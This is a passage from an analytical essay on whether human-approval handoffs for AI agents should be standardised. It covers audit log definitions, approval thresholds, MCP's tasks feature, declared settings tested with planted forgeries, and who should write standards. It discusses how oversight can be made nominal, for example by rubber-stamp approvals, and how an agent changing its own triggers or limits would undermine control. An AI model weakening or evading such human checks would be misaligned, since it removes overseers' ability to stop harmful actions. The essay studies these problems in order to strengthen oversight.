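Auditors also need shared definitions. Two companies might each send 1,000 approval requests, of which overseers refuse 40 and leave 60 unanswered. If the first company logs unanswered requests as refusals and the second counts them separately, they will report refusal rates of 10 per cent and 4 per cent. The first will look more careful, although the overseers at both did the same thing.

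HEM's log rules would make some checks easy to repeat. Each decision has nine required fields, including who decided, what triggered the request and which type of decision it was. The log also must not contain any change to an invoice during a handoff about it. An auditor could use the same short program at every company that uses HEM to find such changes, including a payment made while the manager was still deciding. The program would miss a payment that the runtime left out of the log, so the auditor would need the bank's records too.

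Another argument for common rules is that competition may push companies to drop approvals. In the earlier example, reviewing the $48,000 invoice cost $39.80 and prevented an average loss of $672. A company that bears the full loss has good reason to keep the review. If customers bore most of the loss and the company less than about 6 per cent, dropping the review would save the company money, and a rival that dropped it could charge lower prices.

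A binding rule would remove that advantage, but a voluntary standard might not. Making companies pay for all the harm their agents cause would also remove it, without a prescribed procedure. Liability works less well if customers can't trace a loss to an agent, or if the company can't afford to pay.

Companies have a plausible motive for cutting approvals, since Anthropic's business customers who replaced most approval requests with automated review submit more code changes. But this is not evidence that competition has led companies to drop reviews they would otherwise have kept.

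### The case for local rules

Two of Sato's examples show why it is hard to choose one threshold for every task. In one, a procurement agent sends 47 requests in 90 minutes, and the approver's time per decision falls from 45 seconds to under three, which triggers HEM's block on tired approvers. In the other, an oncologist reviews the next cycle of a patient's chemotherapy. Three seconds might be enough to approve a $90 stationery bill, but it would be alarming for a chemotherapy decision, even the first of the day. Sato describes HEM's default thresholds as suited to general business use and leaves open how to adapt them to countries with different workplace safety laws.

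Fixed thresholds also become outdated. With inflation of 3 per cent a year, a $5,000 limit would be worth about $3,700 in today's money after ten years, so the agent would ask about smaller and smaller purchases even though nobody had decided that it should. Changes to the agent can make a threshold outdated sooner. If a new model halves the error rate, the payment size at which asking is worthwhile roughly doubles. A standard revised every five years could be several models out of date.

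Frequent revision also makes more work for implementers. Sato posted the first version of HEM on 10 May 2026 and had reached version 07 by 5 September, a new version every 17 days on average. Some of the changes were only editorial, but a company that built on HEM would have had to read each version to know which ones.

The most serious objection to a common procedure is that a company can follow it without reviewing anything. If a rule requires human approval, the cheapest way to comply is to pay someone to click "approve", and if the rule blocks people who click too fast, that person can wait 45 seconds before each click. Sato leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight to a later document.

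Leaving handoff rules to implementers doesn't solve this problem, because a company can design a handoff that provides just as little oversight. The objection instead supports checking results, for example by planting a forgery and counting the handoff as a failure if the overseer approves it, however long they waited first.

### What happened to tasks in MCP

MCP recently had to change a feature called tasks, which it had included early. A task lets a tool work for a long time. The tool returns a reference immediately, and the agent's software checks back later for the result. A task can also pause for input, so a tool could use one to send an overseer a question in the middle of a long job.

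The Model Context Protocol specification of 25 November 2025 added experimental support for tasks (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The specification of 28 July 2026 moved tasks out of the core protocol and into an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The proposal for the move lists three problems that came up when people implemented tasks:

- The agent's software had to fetch a list of tools to find out which of them accepted tasks, and developers could easily get this wrong.
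- When a task needed input, the software had to make a call that stayed open until the entire job had finished. If the manager took four hours to answer, the connection would have to last at least that long.
- Servers often couldn't determine which tasks belonged to which caller, so a list of tasks might show one customer's work to another.

The project had other reasons for moving tasks into an extension. Changes elsewhere in MCP had ruled out part of the old design, and Model Context Protocol describes the first version as a stopgap until the project had a formal way to add extensions. The project has only postponed a common rule, since it plans to return tasks to the core once the extension is stable and widely used.

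The change still created work for developers who had built on the old version, because the new one is incompatible with it and they had to migrate. FastMCP is a toolkit for building MCP software. Its developers initially planned to delete its support for tasks and leave users who needed them on an older release. They reversed that decision after learning that tasks had a replacement they could implement.

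This suggests that a new handoff rule should start as an optional extension and become part of the core only after companies have used it. MCP now has stricter rules for changing its core. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), a standards-track proposal can't become final until the project's conformance tests include a matching scenario, and a feature has to remain for at least 12 months after the project marks it for removal.

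The comparison is limited because developers soon notice when a connection hangs, but no error message appears when a manager approves a forgery. A bad rule about human review could stay in place for years before anyone had the evidence to change it.

### Which of the eight parts to standardise

The parts of a handoff differ in how much they gain from a common rule:

| Part | What a common rule could fix | What the company should set |
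|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A field that names the trigger | Money limits, listed actions and confidence thresholds |
| Pause | What "paused" means for the task and for whatever the task affects | Stopping points, and which other work continues |
| Recipient | How to prove that a person has authority over the action | Names, deputies and spending limits |
| Handoff record | The exact action, the reason for stopping, and what nobody has checked | Which documents to attach to each kind of request |
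| Permitted decisions | The meaning of approve, reject, change, abstain and take over | Which of these each overseer may use |
| Time limit and fallback | Fields for the deadline, its time zone and the fallback | How long to wait and what to do then |
| Resumption | One approval covers one exact action, once, after a fresh check | Which facts to check again, and when an approval expires |
| Log | The fields and what they mean, with timeouts separate from refusals | Who may read it, and how long to keep it beyond any legal minimum |

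Rules for resuming work after a handoff probably gain the most from a standard, because an agent that pays twice when it resumes has made a mistake in any business, and the remedies are much the same. Rules for permitted decisions and the log also gain a lot, because a word such as "rejected" is only useful to another firm or an auditor if everybody uses it the same way.

Triggers gain the least, because the best values differ even between two departments of the same company.

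A standard should define what it means for an agent to pause, but implementers should decide when it pauses, because a payment and a database migration can safely stop at different points. The standard can also require that whoever takes over has proof of authority, but the company should choose that person, because only it knows who is available, such as whether the accounts manager is on holiday.

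### Declaring and testing local settings

As a middle course, a standard could require each company to declare, justify and test its settings without prescribing them. Some proposals already contain parts of this. HEM makes companies choose a fallback before they need it, and Schrock's companion draft would have services declare in advance what evidence their actions require.

A declaration for the invoice agent might include this entry, with invented results:

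```
SETTING      Ask the accounts manager about any changed account
             on an invoice above $5,000
REASON       Asking about smaller invoices would double her workload
TEST         50 forgeries mixed into a month of ordinary invoices
RESULT       The trigger stopped 48, and she caught 41 of those
NOT TESTED   Requests that arrive while her deputy is in charge
TEST AGAIN   After any change to the model, the tools or the manager
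```

The whole handoff stopped 41 of the 50 forgeries, or 82 per cent. With only 50 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 69 and 90 per cent. In a test with only five forgeries, a manager who catches just 55 per cent of forgeries on average would still catch all five about one time in 20, and the company could report a perfect score. The standard should therefore set a minimum test size, or at least require companies to report the numbers behind each percentage.

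Declarations have weaknesses too. A company could declare that its agent pays after 60 seconds without an answer, prove that it does exactly that, and comply. Some fixed minimums would help:

- silence never approves an irreversible action
- an agent can't change its own triggers or spending limits
- an approval covers only the action the overseer saw.

Forgers could also use a declaration to keep their invoices just below the published limit. Companies should share exact values with auditors and tell trading partners only what they need to know, such as deadlines and who may approve. A declaration achieves little if nobody reads it, so a customer, insurer or regulator needs a reason to ask for it.

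This seems to be the best available option for a handoff within one company. For a handoff between companies, the firms also need common messages, because two honest declarations can still be incompatible, as Harlow's six hours and the buyer's four working hours were.

### Who would write and check a standard?

Software developers are well placed to write the message formats, and many already do. Some proposals come from individuals or small companies, while larger firms back others. For example, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has authors from Alibaba, Cisco and Okta. AWS contributed MCP's Tasks extension, according to an AWS executive in the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

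Authors may have a financial interest in what they propose. According to an IETF notice, Reece has disclosed a patent filing on a method of authorising agents' actions in connection with the draft on delegation between organisations. The IETF's rules require this disclosure, and it doesn't mean that anyone will have to pay. But a company should check the licensing terms before it builds on the draft.

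Developers shouldn't set the minimum requirements for human review on their own, because companies that sell agents benefit from lenient rules. A regulator or a formal standards body could set them, with advice from people who review requests for a living, since those reviewers know how many requests arrive in an afternoon and which ones they have stopped reading.

Checking also takes two kinds of work. Automated conformance tests can show that a runtime rejects an expired approval or reports a deadline correctly, and CHAP's two implementations pass the same set of these tests. Such tests can't show whether the accounts manager reads what she approves. To check that, someone has to plant forgeries and count how many get through, and this should not be done by the team whose work is being tested. A company's existing auditors could do it, since they already examine how the company controls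 payments.

A study comparing standardised and locally designed handoffs for AI agents would help to decide between the four positions, but none of the main proposals is based on one. Schrock's tests cover only software, and the related evidence from I-PASS covers only handovers between doctors.

Such a study could give the same agent and the same planted forgeries to many accounts departments, and randomly assign each department a standard handoff or one of its own design. It should count genuine payments delayed as well as forgeries caught. It would need roughly 290 forgeries in each group to detect an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent of forgeries caught, and more in practice, because decisions by the same manager tend to be similar. It should also run for several months, since people may read a new form more carefully in its first week than once they are used to it.
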